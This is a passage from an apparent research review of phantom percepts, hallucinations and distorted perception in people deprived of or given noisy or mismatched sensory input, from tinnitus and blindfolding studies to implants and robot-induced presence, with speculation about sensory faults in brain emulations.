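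Recent experiments are consistent with the theories but don't decide between them. In healthy people, noise in one ear reduces the brain's response to sound in the other. *Revealing Pathological Auditory Central Inhibition in Tinnitus*, a 2025 study, found almost no such reduction in people with tinnitus. This suggests weak inhibition but can't show whether the weakness came before the tinnitus. In another 2025 study, *Long-Term Moderate-Level Noise Exposure Caused Hyperexcitability in the Central Auditory System*, animals exposed to moderate noise for a long time had an overactive auditory cortex, and the increase in gain did not depend on damage to the ear. Lost input may therefore be only one of several causes of increased gain.

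| Account | Source of the phantom sound | Time it needs to begin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gain | Amplified firing of the auditory nerve | Hours to days, possibly less in the cortex | Gain also rises in people without tinnitus |
| Precision | Ordinary spontaneous activity that receives more weight | Seconds | Researchers cannot measure the weight directly |
| Erlangen model | Noise from the somatosensory system | Seconds | Little direct evidence in people |
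| Lost inhibition | Neurons freed from inhibition | Minutes, if the proposed mechanism is fast enough | Doubts about when protection by early deafness ends |

These accounts are partly compatible. Attention could make existing noise audible in a silent room, a rapid loss of inhibition could start tinnitus after sudden deafness, and slower changes in gain could then maintain it. The earplug study is still some of the best evidence for gain in people, but it does not show that gain causes most chronic tinnitus.

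The mechanism would determine how soon a fault in an emulation's hearing could cause phantom sound. If slow gain changes were the only cause, a microphone failure lasting a few simulated minutes would not produce it, and an emulation without slow plasticity could not develop tinnitus. If the faster mechanisms also work as proposed, and the builders had copied the relevant noise and inhibition, phantom sound could begin almost as soon as the input stopped.

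### When the phantom sound is music

Some people with hearing loss hear songs or instruments instead of ringing. These musical hallucinations are much rarer than tinnitus and are the closest auditory counterpart to the faces and landscapes seen in CBS. Simple and complex phantom sounds are not always clearly separate. One of Schaette's volunteers heard trains and whistles before the sound turned into ringing.

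Higher gain can explain a steady tone more easily than a melody, because a tone requires only extra activity in one group of channels, while a melody requires activity in the right channels, order and rhythm. That structure probably comes from a generative model, as with complex images. Random activity might resemble a few notes of a familiar song, and the model could then predict the next notes, with too little input from the ear to correct it.

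Reichert and colleagues' network can't test this idea because it learned only still pictures, and a musical version would have to learn sequences. The evidence from patients is also limited. One woman's musical hallucinations faded during severe phantom limb pain and later returned, which would fit a gate between activity and experience, but this is a single case.

Hearing loss may not be necessary either. *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss* cites a study in which sensory deprivation produced phantom sounds as complex as music. A faint tune may be harder to recognise as a hallucination than a constant ringing, because it could be coming from a neighbour's radio.

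## What happens to healthy people deprived of sight and sound?

Most people with failing eyes or ears are old, and many have other illnesses or take medication, so it is hard to tell how much the lost input alone contributes to their phantom percepts. Experiments on healthy volunteers largely avoid this problem. They also show what happens in the first hours and days of deprivation, which doctors rarely observe.

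Psychologists led by Donald Hebb at McGill University in Montreal began the first of these experiments in 1951. According to Zubek's (1972) review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, they wanted to understand brainwashing, a new worry during the Korean War, and the lapses of attention that occur when people watch a radar screen for hours.

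### Goggles, cuffs and a constant hum

Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid male college students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small cubicle for as long as they were willing. Translucent goggles let in light but hid all shapes. Cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips limited touch, and the hum of a fan covered most other sounds.

The students still received light and sound, but with little pattern. They saw steady, diffuse light from a lamp that stayed on day and night, and they heard a steady hum. Zubek calls this "perceptual deprivation" and reserves "sensory deprivation" for experiments that reduce light and sound as far as possible.

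According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, the students first saw dots or lines. Later they saw livelier scenes, such as rows of little yellow men in black caps, or squirrels carrying sacks across the snow. They also found it hard to concentrate, and their arithmetic got worse.

Doane's McGill thesis, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), gives figures for the first 29 students. Four were confident that they had not hallucinated, and seven were unsure whether they had been awake or when the images began. For the other 18, the images began after 9 to 85 hours. The average was 33 hours, but a few late cases raised it, and half of the 18 saw images within 20 hours.

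Doane then isolated another 13 students for up to five days, and nine of them hallucinated. The first images appeared between half an hour and 55 hours after the start. Most students saw them only with their eyes closed, at least at first, and had little control over them. When Doane asked one student to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

To find out whether the diffuse light mattered, Doane put five students in complete darkness while they were hallucinating. The images became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded. Within two hours they had disappeared in three students and become much weaker in the other two. Two more students wore opaque masks for most of their isolation, and both reported hallucinations almost as soon as Doane replaced the masks with translucent ones.

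This resembles Reichert and colleagues' network, which hallucinated more readily with noisy input than with blank input. The comparison is loose, because the network received random dots and the students saw an even glow. But it suggests that an emulation whose camera froze on a grey frame might be more likely to hallucinate than one whose camera went dark.

Doane also had four students wear only the mask while they talked, listened to the radio and walked around. Two of them hallucinated, and one of the two first did so during a walk outdoors. Loneliness, boredom and immobility were therefore not needed to cause hallucinations, though four people are too few to show whether those conditions add to the effect.

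#### Bent floors and bright colours

The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students' vision was no longer restricted, but 12 of the 13 then saw the scene shimmer or drift, and eight found colours unusually bright. Floorboards seemed to curve up into a ridge or down into a hollow. Most of these effects wore off within 20 minutes.

If the students' visual neurons had become more excitable, the return of normal input might have made colours look bright, much as the adapted unit overreacted when its input returned. The curved floors are harder to explain this way.

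Doane gave the students visual tests before and after isolation, and compared their changes with those of 13 students who were not isolated. Four of the 21 measures changed significantly more in the isolated group, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The students began the tests about 20 minutes after coming out, so the tests may have missed most of the effect. But Zubek reports that later studies in several countries, including 14-day studies at Manitoba, found no such distortions, and that nobody had explained why.

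### Darkness and silence at Princeton

At Princeton University, Jack Vernon and colleagues kept volunteers in a dark, soundproof room, usually for two to four days, and found almost none of the McGill effects. Of four people asked about their sight after two days, none reported trouble focusing, unusually strong colours or a lost sense of depth. Some kinds of learning improved. Princeton University's *From the Archives* (2005) quotes Tom Wonnacott, a graduate student who came out after 96 hours and said he had "never seen the world so beautiful". The blue sky and lush green trees he described might have been a mild form of the McGill colour effect, or he might just have been glad to be outside.

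Researchers at the Human Resources Research Office, which worked for the US Army, had a similar experience. Nine of its staff went into dark rooms for up to four days, according to a collection of papers the office issued in 1962. Seven stayed to the end. Most saw flashes of light, which one compared to a broken film projector, but nobody had a full hallucination. A few of the researchers then put on frosted goggles to see whether diffuse light would make the difference. They saw nothing compelling either, but the paper does not give the time they spent wearing the goggles.

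Darkness may still explain part of the difference between the McGill and Princeton results, and how active the subjects were may explain another part. Doane's students hallucinated more when they were restless or uncomfortable, and people in a dark, silent room tend to sleep through much of the first day. The laboratories also disagreed about what to count as a hallucination.

### What counted as a hallucination?

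In the published studies, Zubek found many reports of hallucinations in most experiments lasting between one and 12 hours, but few or none in most of those lasting between one and 16 days. This is odd because if deprivation causes hallucinations, longer deprivation should produce more of them.

Researchers defined hallucinations differently. The Princeton and Manitoba groups counted an image as a hallucination only if the person believed it was a real object, could look around it, and could not make it come or go. The short studies generally counted anything people said they saw in front of their eyes.

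In 1967, Weinstein and colleagues showed how much the definition matters by applying three versions of it to the same 71 people, who had spent three days in sensory deprivation.

| What counted as a hallucination | Share of the 71 people |
|---|---|
| Seeing lights, spots, patterns or familiar objects | 74% |
| The same, but outside the person's control | 23% |
| The same, and seeming real at least at first | 2% |

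The strictest version would exclude most people with Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS), because they know that what they see isn't real. The loosest version is too broad, since it includes both the faint specks that many people notice whenever they close their eyes and pictures they imagined deliberately. The middle figure of 23% is the fairest estimate of how many people had involuntary images, although it still includes people who saw only lights or spots.

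### How much did suggestion contribute?

People in an experiment often try to work out what the researchers expect, and may then notice or report more of it. Doane had told his students to report any "visual images" that appeared. Zubek cites an argument that suggestion isn't the whole explanation, because neither the first McGill students nor the researchers expected hallucinations. Later volunteers, however, could have read about them in the press.

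To test the effect of instructions, HumRRO researchers had 80 army recruits lie in the dark for ten minutes, wearing opaque goggles, and then describe what they saw. They told half of the recruits that everyone has visual sensations in the dark because of the way the eye works, and the other half that psychiatric patients claim to see such things. The first group reported more sensations, and more complex ones.

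The recruits who had heard about psychiatric patients still reported seeing things fairly often. Of all 80 recruits, 55 said the objects seemed to be outside them, and 14 said they had felt compelled to report something. Suggestion therefore changed how much people reported, but probably did not cause all the reports. Recruits who feared looking mentally ill may also have kept quiet about some of what they saw.

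#### Isolation without deprivation

Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe went further in 1964 by staging a deprivation experiment without the deprivation. Their volunteers spent four hours alone in an ordinary, well-lit room. Beforehand, half of them met an experimenter in a white coat, who took a medical history, had them sign a release form, and pointed out a tray of emergency drugs and a "panic button" that would end the session. The other half saw none of these things and were told they were the control group.

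The volunteers who had seen the tray and the button showed more of the symptoms that earlier studies had blamed on deprivation, such as restlessness, anxiety and perceptual oddities. *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) describes the result as evidence that such cues alone could produce "sensory deprivation" effects.

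That is a serious problem for any study that measures only anxiety, confusion or vague changes in perception. It is less of a problem for detailed, unexpected images like the yellow men, because a panic button might lead someone to expect an unpleasant time, but not anything so specific.

#### The army's controlled experiment

HumRRO's main study, reported in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966), avoided many of these weaknesses. 401 soldiers volunteered after seeing the cubicles. The researchers chose 176 of them at random to spend four days alone in the dark and quiet, and another 176 to live normally on the base. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early.

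In one part of the study, 35 isolated men and 37 controls described everything they saw during a set period in the dark. The isolated men had spent two or three days in their cubicles, while the controls had just come in from normal life. The two groups reported sensations almost equally often. On a scale from 1 for lights to 4 for whole scenes, the average complexity was 1.73 in the isolated group and 1.64 in the controls. The two men who reported the most sensations, 83 and 98, were both controls.

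The isolated men did report far more images when they looked back on the whole four days. Myers and colleagues attribute this to opportunity, since these men had spent four days in the dark and the controls less than an hour. On their account, days of deprivation did not make the images more likely in any given half hour.

This is the best evidence against the idea that images build up steadily as the brain adapts to darkness. It does not refute the McGill results, because the soldiers were in darkness rather than diffuse light, and a few men could have developed complex hallucinations without changing the average much.

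Drowsiness also seemed to matter, as it does in CBS. In another experiment, the complexity of the reports changed if people first lay in the dark for 30 minutes, but not if they did mental arithmetic towards the end of that time to stay awake.

### Five days in a blindfold

Merabet, Maguire and colleagues came across hallucinations while studying how the brain reorganises itself during temporary blindness (*Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, 2004). They randomly assigned 31 healthy adults to groups with and without blindfolds, and gave some people in each group lessons in Braille and other touch exercises. Thirteen people wore a lightproof blindfold for five days. Photographic paper inside it would have shown whether anyone had peeked.

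The participants carried tape recorders and described their thoughts, feelings and perceptions whenever they liked. The researchers did not ask about hallucinations or explain what the recordings were for. Ten of the 13 blindfolded people had visual hallucinations, compared with none of the 18 who could see. At least seven of the ten had their first within about 24 hours, including three within a few hours. One woman had none until the fourth day, when she saw only flashing lights.

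A 24-year-old man saw flashes at first, then trees and landscapes. By the end of the second day he had trouble walking because he kept seeing obstacles, including mounds of pebbles with a stream running between them. Another man saw a turning skull and an old woman in an airplane seat while he listened to Mozart's *Requiem*. A 20-year-old woman saw butterflies, lions, and sunsets too bright to look at. Most people enjoyed the images, but a green face with big eyes frightened one woman, who knew she was standing in front of a mirror.

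Several hallucinations matched what the person was doing. One woman saw her hands move and leave a trail of light when she reached for something. Another felt she could see a water pitcher as she poured from it. Merabet and colleagues suggest that signals from other parts of the brain organised random activity in the visual cortex into a fitting image. A generative model in the brain would do much the same, since it could use the hand's position to predict what the hand should look like.

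Participants reported no hallucinations during the Braille lessons or in the brain scanner, when they were concentrating on touch. This concentration may have prevented hallucinations or kept participants from noticing or mentioning them.

The difference between ten out of 13 and none out of 18 is far too large to be due to chance. Suggestion is a less likely explanation here than in the older studies because the researchers asked no leading questions, but people who wear a blindfold for five days may still expect to see odd things. The ten include one person who saw only flashes and others who saw a single brief image. The count would probably still be high under Weinstein and colleagues' middle definition, since none of the participants could make the images appear or disappear at will.

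The high rate is surprising given the results from Princeton and the army. Perhaps the main difference is that the blindfolded people led fairly normal lives. They walked, ate, exercised and listened to music, and many of their images appeared during such activities. These activities gave the brain fresh information about what it should have been seeing. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by comparing active and resting people wearing the same kind of blindfold.

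Longer blindfolding is very rare. Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues (2008), in *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding*, studied a healthy 37-year-old woman who wore a blindfold for three weeks and developed hallucinations. They compared her brain activity during the hallucinations with her activity while she imagined things. A single case can't show how common such hallucinations are, but it shows that they can continue despite three weeks of adaptation.

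#### What changes in the visual cortex

Merabet and colleagues cite an experiment by Boroojerdi and colleagues, who tested the visual cortex of healthy people after a short period without light. Magnetic stimulation and fMRI both showed that the visual cortex had become more excitable, and the change began within minutes.

That is probably too fast for homeostatic plasticity, so a quick loss of inhibition is more likely. But the people in Merabet's study usually saw nothing for at least several hours, so higher excitability alone is not enough to produce images. Their brains may have needed to adapt further, or the raised activity may have crossed the threshold for an image only occasionally. The delay fits the quiet period in Reichert and colleagues' network.

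In nine of the ten people, the hallucinations stopped when the blindfold came off, and in the tenth they continued for a few hours. This quick end fits a change in precision better than it fits slow adaptation, as it did in the patients who had an eye uncovered.

### Fifteen minutes in a dark, silent chamber

Mason and Brady (2009) tested a much shorter period, having people sit alone for 15 minutes in a chamber that shut out light and sound. They compared people who often have hallucination-like experiences in daily life with people who rarely do. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) reports that both groups described more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after the chamber than after a 20-minute break outside it. The hallucination-prone group had the stronger perceptual distortions.

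The result suggests that people differ in susceptibility before they lose any input, which CBS research has not been able to show. However, the participants had a panic button. Mind Hacks points out that this was one of the props in Orne and Scheibe's study, and people who often have strange experiences may respond especially strongly to such a cue. A comparison group with the same button in a lit room would have helped separate the effect of the button from the effect of deprivation.

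Fifteen minutes is too short for slow adaptation, so people were probably noticing spontaneous activity that normal input hides, as with phantom sounds in a silent room. Some may have interpreted that activity more elaborately than others.

### Why flotation tanks calm people

In the 1950s and 1960s, some researchers put volunteers in a tank of slowly moving water at 34.5°C, wearing nothing but a blackout mask. Zubek calls this the most severe form of deprivation and writes that nobody could stand it for more than about eight hours. People now pay for something similar in modern flotation tanks, where they lie in the dark on warm, very salty water that holds them up, usually for about an hour.

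Barabasz and colleagues noted in 1991 that researchers had come to see restricted stimulation as beneficial. Later trials support this for mood. In 2018, Feinstein and colleagues had 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders float for an hour, and their anxiety fell sharply. That trial did not randomly assign patients to a comparison treatment, so expectation and an hour's rest could account for some of the improvement.

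Hruby and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design, in which fifty healthy people spent one hour in a flotation tank and another on a warm waterbed in a dark, quiet room, in random order. They felt more relaxed and less anxious after floating. They also had more unusual experiences in the tank, mainly a loss of the boundary between the body and the water and a distorted sense of time. The more strongly people lost this sense of a boundary, the more their anxiety tended to drop.

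Both conditions were dark and quiet, so the trial isolates the effect of floating rather than that of darkness and silence. Participants also almost certainly knew which condition they were in, and many people expect a flotation tank to be relaxing. Still, participants reported feeling calm, which makes it hard to argue that reduced input is unpleasant in itself. The tank sessions were short and voluntary, unlike coercive isolation, and nobody showed participants a tray of emergency drugs.

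### How soon do the effects appear?

The times below are for people. They would also apply to an emulation that had copied the mechanisms responsible, but in simulated time. At 100 times ordinary speed, 12 simulated hours without sight would pass in just over seven real minutes, perhaps before an operator noticed that the camera had failed.

| Time without normal input | Effect | Does it rest on a controlled study? |
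|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Phantom sounds in a silent room | No, because there was no comparison with ordinary background noise |
| 10 minutes | Flashes and patterns in the dark, sometimes objects | Partly. HumRRO varied the instructions but not the darkness |
| 15 minutes | Perceptual distortions, paranoid thoughts and low mood | Partly. Mason and Brady retested the same people after a break but did not control for suggestion |
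| Under an hour | A more excitable visual cortex | Partly. Boroojerdi and colleagues measured the change directly, but it need not cause images |
| 1 hour | Calm, blurred body boundaries and distorted time in a flotation tank | Yes, against a waterbed in a dark, quiet room |
| A few hours to 1 day | First hallucinations in most blindfolded people who have them | Yes for the hallucinations, which the sighted group did not have. The timing comes from only ten people |
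| 9 hours to 3½ days | First hallucinations in diffuse light and constant hum, in the early McGill experiments | No |
| 2 to 4 days | Visual sensations in the dark that are no more frequent or complex than those of people who have just entered it | Yes, with random assignment |
| 4 days | Boredom, restlessness and confusion about time in a dark, quiet cubicle | Partly. The controls lived normally, but much of the evidence is what the isolated men said about their stay |
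| 3 weeks | Continued hallucinations in a blindfold | No, a single case |

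## What happens when input is noisy or mismatched?

Researchers can study noisy input by giving healthy people sights and sounds that have no pattern, and mismatched input by giving them signals that conflict with what their bodies are doing. People with electronic implants in the eye, ear or brain are the closest human examples of receiving input in the wrong code.

### Uniform light and steady noise

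A Ganzfeld, German for "whole field", is a view with the same colour and brightness everywhere, much like the one through the McGill goggles. Researchers now usually create one by taping half a ping-pong ball over each eye and shining a light on the halves, while playing steady noise through headphones.

Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ*, compared the Ganzfeld with a flickering screen. Thirty adults spent 25 minutes in the Ganzfeld and 15 minutes watching a monitor flash black and red ten times a second. Half started with the flicker. They all pressed one key when an image appeared and another when it faded, briefly described what they had seen, and drew it afterwards.

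With flicker, simple images such as lines, circles and tunnels most often began about a minute and a half into the session. Complex ones, such as a dog or an eye, peaked at about four and a half minutes. In the Ganzfeld, simple images peaked at about four and a half minutes and complex ones at about 14 minutes. The Ganzfeld images tended to be fainter and less regular than those from flicker, and people described swirls, bubbles and clouds.

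Simple images were nearly six times as frequent per minute with flicker as in the Ganzfeld, while the rate of complex images did not differ significantly, so complex images made up about 20% of the total in the Ganzfeld and 8% with flicker. Shenyan and colleagues conclude that signals from the eye drive the simple images, while the complex ones depend more on higher areas of the brain. They go too far in calling the rates of complex images equivalent, because their estimates imply about 1.6 times as many with flicker, and 30 people are too few to distinguish that from no difference.

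Suggestion may also have contributed, because the researchers told everyone they might see patterns, animals or faces. But people who had many hallucinations in one condition tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.55), which suggests that some people are more susceptible in both conditions.

### Flickering light

The physiologist Jan Purkinje described flicker hallucinations in 1819, after waving his hand between his closed eyes and a candle. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* (Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research since then. Most people see coloured, moving geometric patterns when a bright light flashes between about 5 and 50 times a second. The patterns disappear quickly when the light goes off.

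Flicker is regular, so it isn't noise in the strict sense. Making the flashes irregular weakens the hallucinations. *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena* reports that grids, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals were most intense with regular flicker at ten flashes a second. That rate is within the range of the brain's alpha rhythm, and one theory is that the two lock together. Random dots made hallucinations easier to produce in Reichert and colleagues' network, but in people a rhythmic fault may produce stronger hallucinations than a random one. It can also be more dangerous, because flicker can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects about one person in 10,000 over a lifetime.

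Complex scenes are less closely tied to the flashes. Some people report them at three flashes a second, which is too slow to produce the usual patterns. They are also more common at public events with music than in laboratories. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)*, an analysis of written reports from visitors to the Dreamachine strobe installation, found experiences with stories and recognisable content as well as simple patterns. These visitors had come for an unusual experience, so expectation could explain part of the difference from laboratory results.

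Flickering light does not make everyone hallucinate. In *Flickering Stimuli Do Not Reliably Induce Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson's Disease*, a strobe light caused hallucinations in only four of 16 patients, even though the disease itself often causes them.

### Why people see tunnels and spirals

Some of these shapes follow from the way the primary visual cortex maps the visual field. *Neural field equations with time-periodic external inputs and some applications* (2024) describes the map as approximately logarithmic near the centre of gaze. If a point lies at a distance r from the centre and at an angle θ around it, its position on the cortex is roughly:

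horizontal position = ln r

vertical position = θ

Distances of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 degrees from the centre have natural logarithms of about 0, 1, 2 and 3, so points at those distances are evenly spaced on the cortex. If evenly spaced stripes of activity form there, the person should see rings that get further apart towards the edge, like the walls of a tunnel.

| Activity on the cortex | What the person should see |
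|---|---|
| Stripes at fixed values of ln r | Rings or a tunnel |
| Stripes at fixed values of θ | Rays or a fan |
| Diagonal stripes | Spirals |
| Two sets of stripes that cross | A cobweb or chequerboard |

In the late 1970s, Ermentrout and Cowan explained mathematically how stripes could arise. In their model, neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. If the cortex becomes excitable enough, uniform activity breaks up into alternating active and quiet bands. In 2011, Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout added simulated flicker and obtained several of the patterns that people report.

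Real images can interact with this tendency, as in the MacKay effect, where a fan of fine rays makes people see faint rings across it. *A mathematical model of the visual MacKay effect* (2023) attributes the rings to the same map, on which rays and rings become stripes at right angles to each other.

The models explain only part of what people see. They predict patterns arranged around the centre of gaze, but Hewitt and colleagues note that people also report lattices with no centre, visual noise and chaotic motion. Still, the models offer an unusually specific prediction for emulations. If a simulated visual cortex reproduced both the map and the local connections, its operators could look for the stripes directly.

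### What people see with a retinal implant

Retinal implants are for people whose light receptors have died. A camera on a pair of glasses sends its picture to a processor, which controls electrodes on the retina that stimulate the surviving cells. Each electrode excites many cells that would normally fire in different patterns, so the brain receives signals that depend on the scene but differ from the patterns a healthy retina would send.

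Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?*, observed and interviewed 16 people who had retinal implants with 60 or 150 electrodes. All 16 had once been able to see. The implants' designers had hoped that each electrode would produce one dot of light and that the dots would form a picture, as on an electronic scoreboard.

When technicians first switched on single electrodes, one person saw "exploding, pink popcorn" and another saw red diamonds, sometimes in a cluster. A man saw bright yellow half circles moving to the right, but when the technicians repeated the pulse with the same settings, he saw a dimmer, smaller shape. Other people were unsure whether they had seen anything. Blindness gave some of them a constant background of shifting light and shadow, which made the signal harder to pick out.

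About two weeks later, the technicians turned on the camera, and all the electrodes could work together. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska write that things became "much more chaotic and 'noisy'". One man saw a sheet of white paper moving past as a blinking, curved light. The implant covered at most 20 degrees of the visual field, and the image faded within seconds unless users kept moving their heads.

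People learned through training which flashes went with which objects. One woman recognised a car by combining the reflections from its bumper, bonnet and window. A man recognised a tree from a vertical line with many small flashes above it. Another man, who did well in tests with striped patterns, said the stripes did not look like the lines he remembered. He had learned to call them lines because he knew that was what they were.

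Everyone agreed that the flashes themselves did not change, even over years. Using the implant also remained tiring, and many people eventually stopped. One researcher said none of the 12 people in his study still used theirs two years later. The interviews may understate the problems, because some users feared that complaining would hurt their chances of getting the next device.

Performance tests are more encouraging. *First Human Results With the 256 Channel Intelligent Micro Implant Eye* reports that over 90 days of training, five users steadily improved at locating squares, judging movement and finding their way. In *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters*, one of three people with a 1,500-pixel chip could name cutlery and fruit and read words in large letters without training. *Assessment of the Electronic Retinal Implant Alpha AMS in Restoring Vision* lists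 things that users of a similar chip could make out at home, including a kettle and the sea against the sky.

These results are compatible with the interviews, because people can get better at interpreting flashes that still look the same. Test scores alone would therefore not reliably show whether an emulation's sight had become normal.

#### Stimulating the cortex directly

An implant in the visual cortex bypasses the eye. Brindley and Lewin reported in 1968 that a blind woman with such an implant saw small spots of light. In 2020, Beauchamp and colleagues found that when several electrodes fired at once, people saw only a collection of spots and could not easily recognise a letter. When the signals were timed so that the stimulation traced the letter's outline, both sighted and blind people recognised it.

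There are few first-person accounts of living with cortical implants. For *Aligning Visual Prosthetic Development With Implantee Needs* (2024), Nadolskis, Turkstra and colleagues interviewed six people with either a retinal implant or Orion, a cortical implant, because researchers still lacked a systematic account of how people used these devices in daily life.

### Why cochlear implants work better

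A cochlear implant uses a microphone and about 12 to 22 electrodes to stimulate the auditory nerve. When doctors first switch it on, adults who lost their hearing often report hearing beeps, or voices that sound like robots or cartoon characters. One reason is that the electrodes rarely reach the deepest part of the cochlea, which handles the lowest pitches, so low sounds stimulate nerve fibres that normally carry higher ones.

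In 1999, Rosen, Faulkner and Wilkinson imitated this mismatch for people with normal hearing. Listeners understood 64% of the words in sentences when the simulated speech had the correct pitch range, but only about 1% when the researchers shifted it upwards. After about three hours of practice, they understood 30% of the shifted words.

Real users also improve, usually most in the first three to six months. Many can eventually follow speech in quiet places, and some can use the telephone. Background noise remains difficult, and music often never sounds right, because the implant conveys pitch poorly.

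The sound heard through a cochlear implant may change with experience, unlike the flashes from a retinal implant. Reiss and colleagues reported in 2007 that the pitch people heard from an electrode could shift by up to two octaves over months or years, often towards the pitch the processor had assigned to it. Understanding speech also takes less detail than seeing, and listeners get constant feedback from conversation. An emulation's chances of adapting would probably depend on which sense had the fault, how much useful information still got through, and whether its builders had copied the relevant plasticity.

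### When touch becomes light

Input through the wrong sense can also produce a visual percept. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues trained 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months (*Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, 2011). A device pressed lines of small pins into one palm, and the participants tried to identify each line's direction.

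In the last three weeks, seven of the blind people began to see flashes, which grew into lines that almost always matched the direction of the touch. Four of them said the touch became less noticeable. None of the sighted people saw anything, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time. EEG recordings suggested that the visual cortex had begun to respond to the touch in the seven who saw lines, but not in the other blind participants.

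Practice does not always make an odd percept fade. In these seven people, it created the percept of lines and made it more vivid. The lines were not phantom percepts in the usual sense, because they matched a real stimulus.

### An upside-down world

In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. In his longest experiment, he wore them for eight days and covered his eyes whenever he took them off. At first the scene seemed to swing when he moved his head, he reached in the wrong direction, and he felt slightly sick. By the end he moved around easily, and things sometimes seemed upright, especially when he was active. After he removed the lenses, he found normal sight bewildering for several hours.

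In 1999, Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting goggles for six to ten days. The participants learned to act skilfully, but none reported that the world had come to look upright. The study tested a belief that many people had taken from Stratton's account, that the brain eventually turns the image the right way up.

Smaller distortions can affect how things look even after they end. James Gibson reported in 1933 that when people wore prisms that made straight lines look curved, the curve gradually became weaker. When they took the prisms off, straight lines seemed to bend the other way. Deprived neurons overshoot in a similar way when their input returns. Repairing an emulation's sensory interface could therefore cause a new false percept.

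### When sight and balance disagree

Motion sickness occurs when signals about movement conflict with one another or with what the brain expects. In a common laboratory test, a person sits still inside a turning drum with striped walls. Most people soon feel that they are turning and the drum is still, and in typical experiments roughly half become nauseated. The sense of turning is an organised false percept because it has a definite direction and speed.

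Motion sickness usually eases with repeated exposure. About two-thirds of astronauts feel sick when they first become weightless, but most recover within about three days. People who lost the use of both inner ears long ago rarely get motion sick, so the nausea seems to depend on balance signals. But suddenly losing the signals from one ear can make the room appear to spin for days, because the brain compares the firing from the two sides. In an emulation, replacing one inner ear's signals with zeros might be worse than leaving out both ears.

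Robot bodies can create the same conflict. In *V-DART*, a 2026 test, people controlled a robot through a virtual-reality headset. Most reported no sickness, but one became noticeably dizzy when the displayed scene shifted as the robot turned.

### Delayed voices and hands

When people hear their own voice through headphones about a fifth of a second late, many slow down, speak louder, and repeat or slur syllables. Bernard Lee described this effect in 1950. The voice they hear is clear, so the problem is in controlling speech. The effect varies a great deal from person to person, and practice reduces it but doesn't always remove it.

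Delayed visual feedback can instead weaken the sense that a hand is one's own. In *‘Robot’ Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Ismail and Shimada (2016) showed people a computer-generated hand that copied their movements after a delay of 90 to 590 milliseconds. People felt more strongly that they owned and controlled the hand when the delay was below 190 milliseconds. According to *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self*, the sense of ownership had almost disappeared at 290 milliseconds, but a weaker sense of control remained.

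If these limits held in an emulation running at ten times ordinary speed, a network delay of 30 real milliseconds would exceed them, because feedback would arrive 300 simulated milliseconds late.

### A robot that makes people feel a presence

Delayed touch can make healthy people feel that someone is standing behind them. Blanke, Pozeg and colleagues first produced this effect with a pair of robots in *Neurological and Robot-Controlled Induction of an Apparition* (2014). Bernasconi, Blondiaux and colleagues detail the method in *Neuroscience robotics for controlled induction and real-time assessment of hallucinations*. Blindfolded people with steady noise in their headphones put a finger into a robot in front of them and make a poking movement about once a second. A second robot makes the same movements against their backs.

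If the touch comes immediately, people tend to feel that they are touching their own back, even though their arm is stretched out in front of them. If it comes half a second late, they more often feel that someone else is touching them or standing nearby. Blanke and colleagues think the brain wrongly attributes signals from the person's own body to someone else.

Five participants felt someone behind them, although they had all seen the robots (Yong, 2014, *It’s Behind You! Robot Creates Feeling of Ghostly Presence*). People reported this feeling after about three minutes of delayed touch, and some counted as many as four presences (NCCR-Synapsy, *Neuroscientists awaken ghosts… hidden in our cortex*). Two people found it so disturbing that they asked to stop (Scientific American, *This Robot Messes with Your Brain Until You Feel a “Ghostly Presence”*).

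The average effect is much milder. Albert, Potheegadoo and colleagues (2024), in *Numerosity estimation of virtual humans as a digital-robotic marker for hallucinations*, asked 28 healthy people to rate the feeling of a presence from 0 to 6. The average was 2.29 with the delay and 1.50 without it. Two other studies from Blanke's laboratory found averages of 1.75 against 1.25, and 2.54 against 1.88. The ratings varied widely, so many people probably felt little or nothing. The ratings without a delay are too high to fit what one of the original researchers told Scientific American, that people feel a presence only when there is a delay.

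Two results make it unlikely that people were only reporting what they thought the researchers wanted. Bernasconi and colleagues varied the delay at random between 0 and 500 milliseconds and found that longer delays made people more likely to report a presence. Albert's team used a less obvious test, in which people spent 30 seconds with the robots, then saw a virtual room for a fifth of a second and estimated how many people or boxes it contained. Delayed touch made them overestimate the number of people slightly more, but not the number of boxes. EPFL's *Illusory presence alters extrastriate processing of visual humans* (2025) links the effect to activity in parietal and visual brain areas.

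Participants also lacked normal sight and hearing in both conditions. The comparison shows that delay strengthens the feeling, but the same delay might have much less effect on someone who can see that the room is empty.

### Is "chaotic sensation" the right description?

One might expect a brain with badly connected senses to experience chaos. The evidence from people is more varied.

| Input | Typical result | Organised false percepts | Effect of practice |
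|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform light and steady noise | Faint shapes and colours | Sometimes objects or scenes | Little studied |
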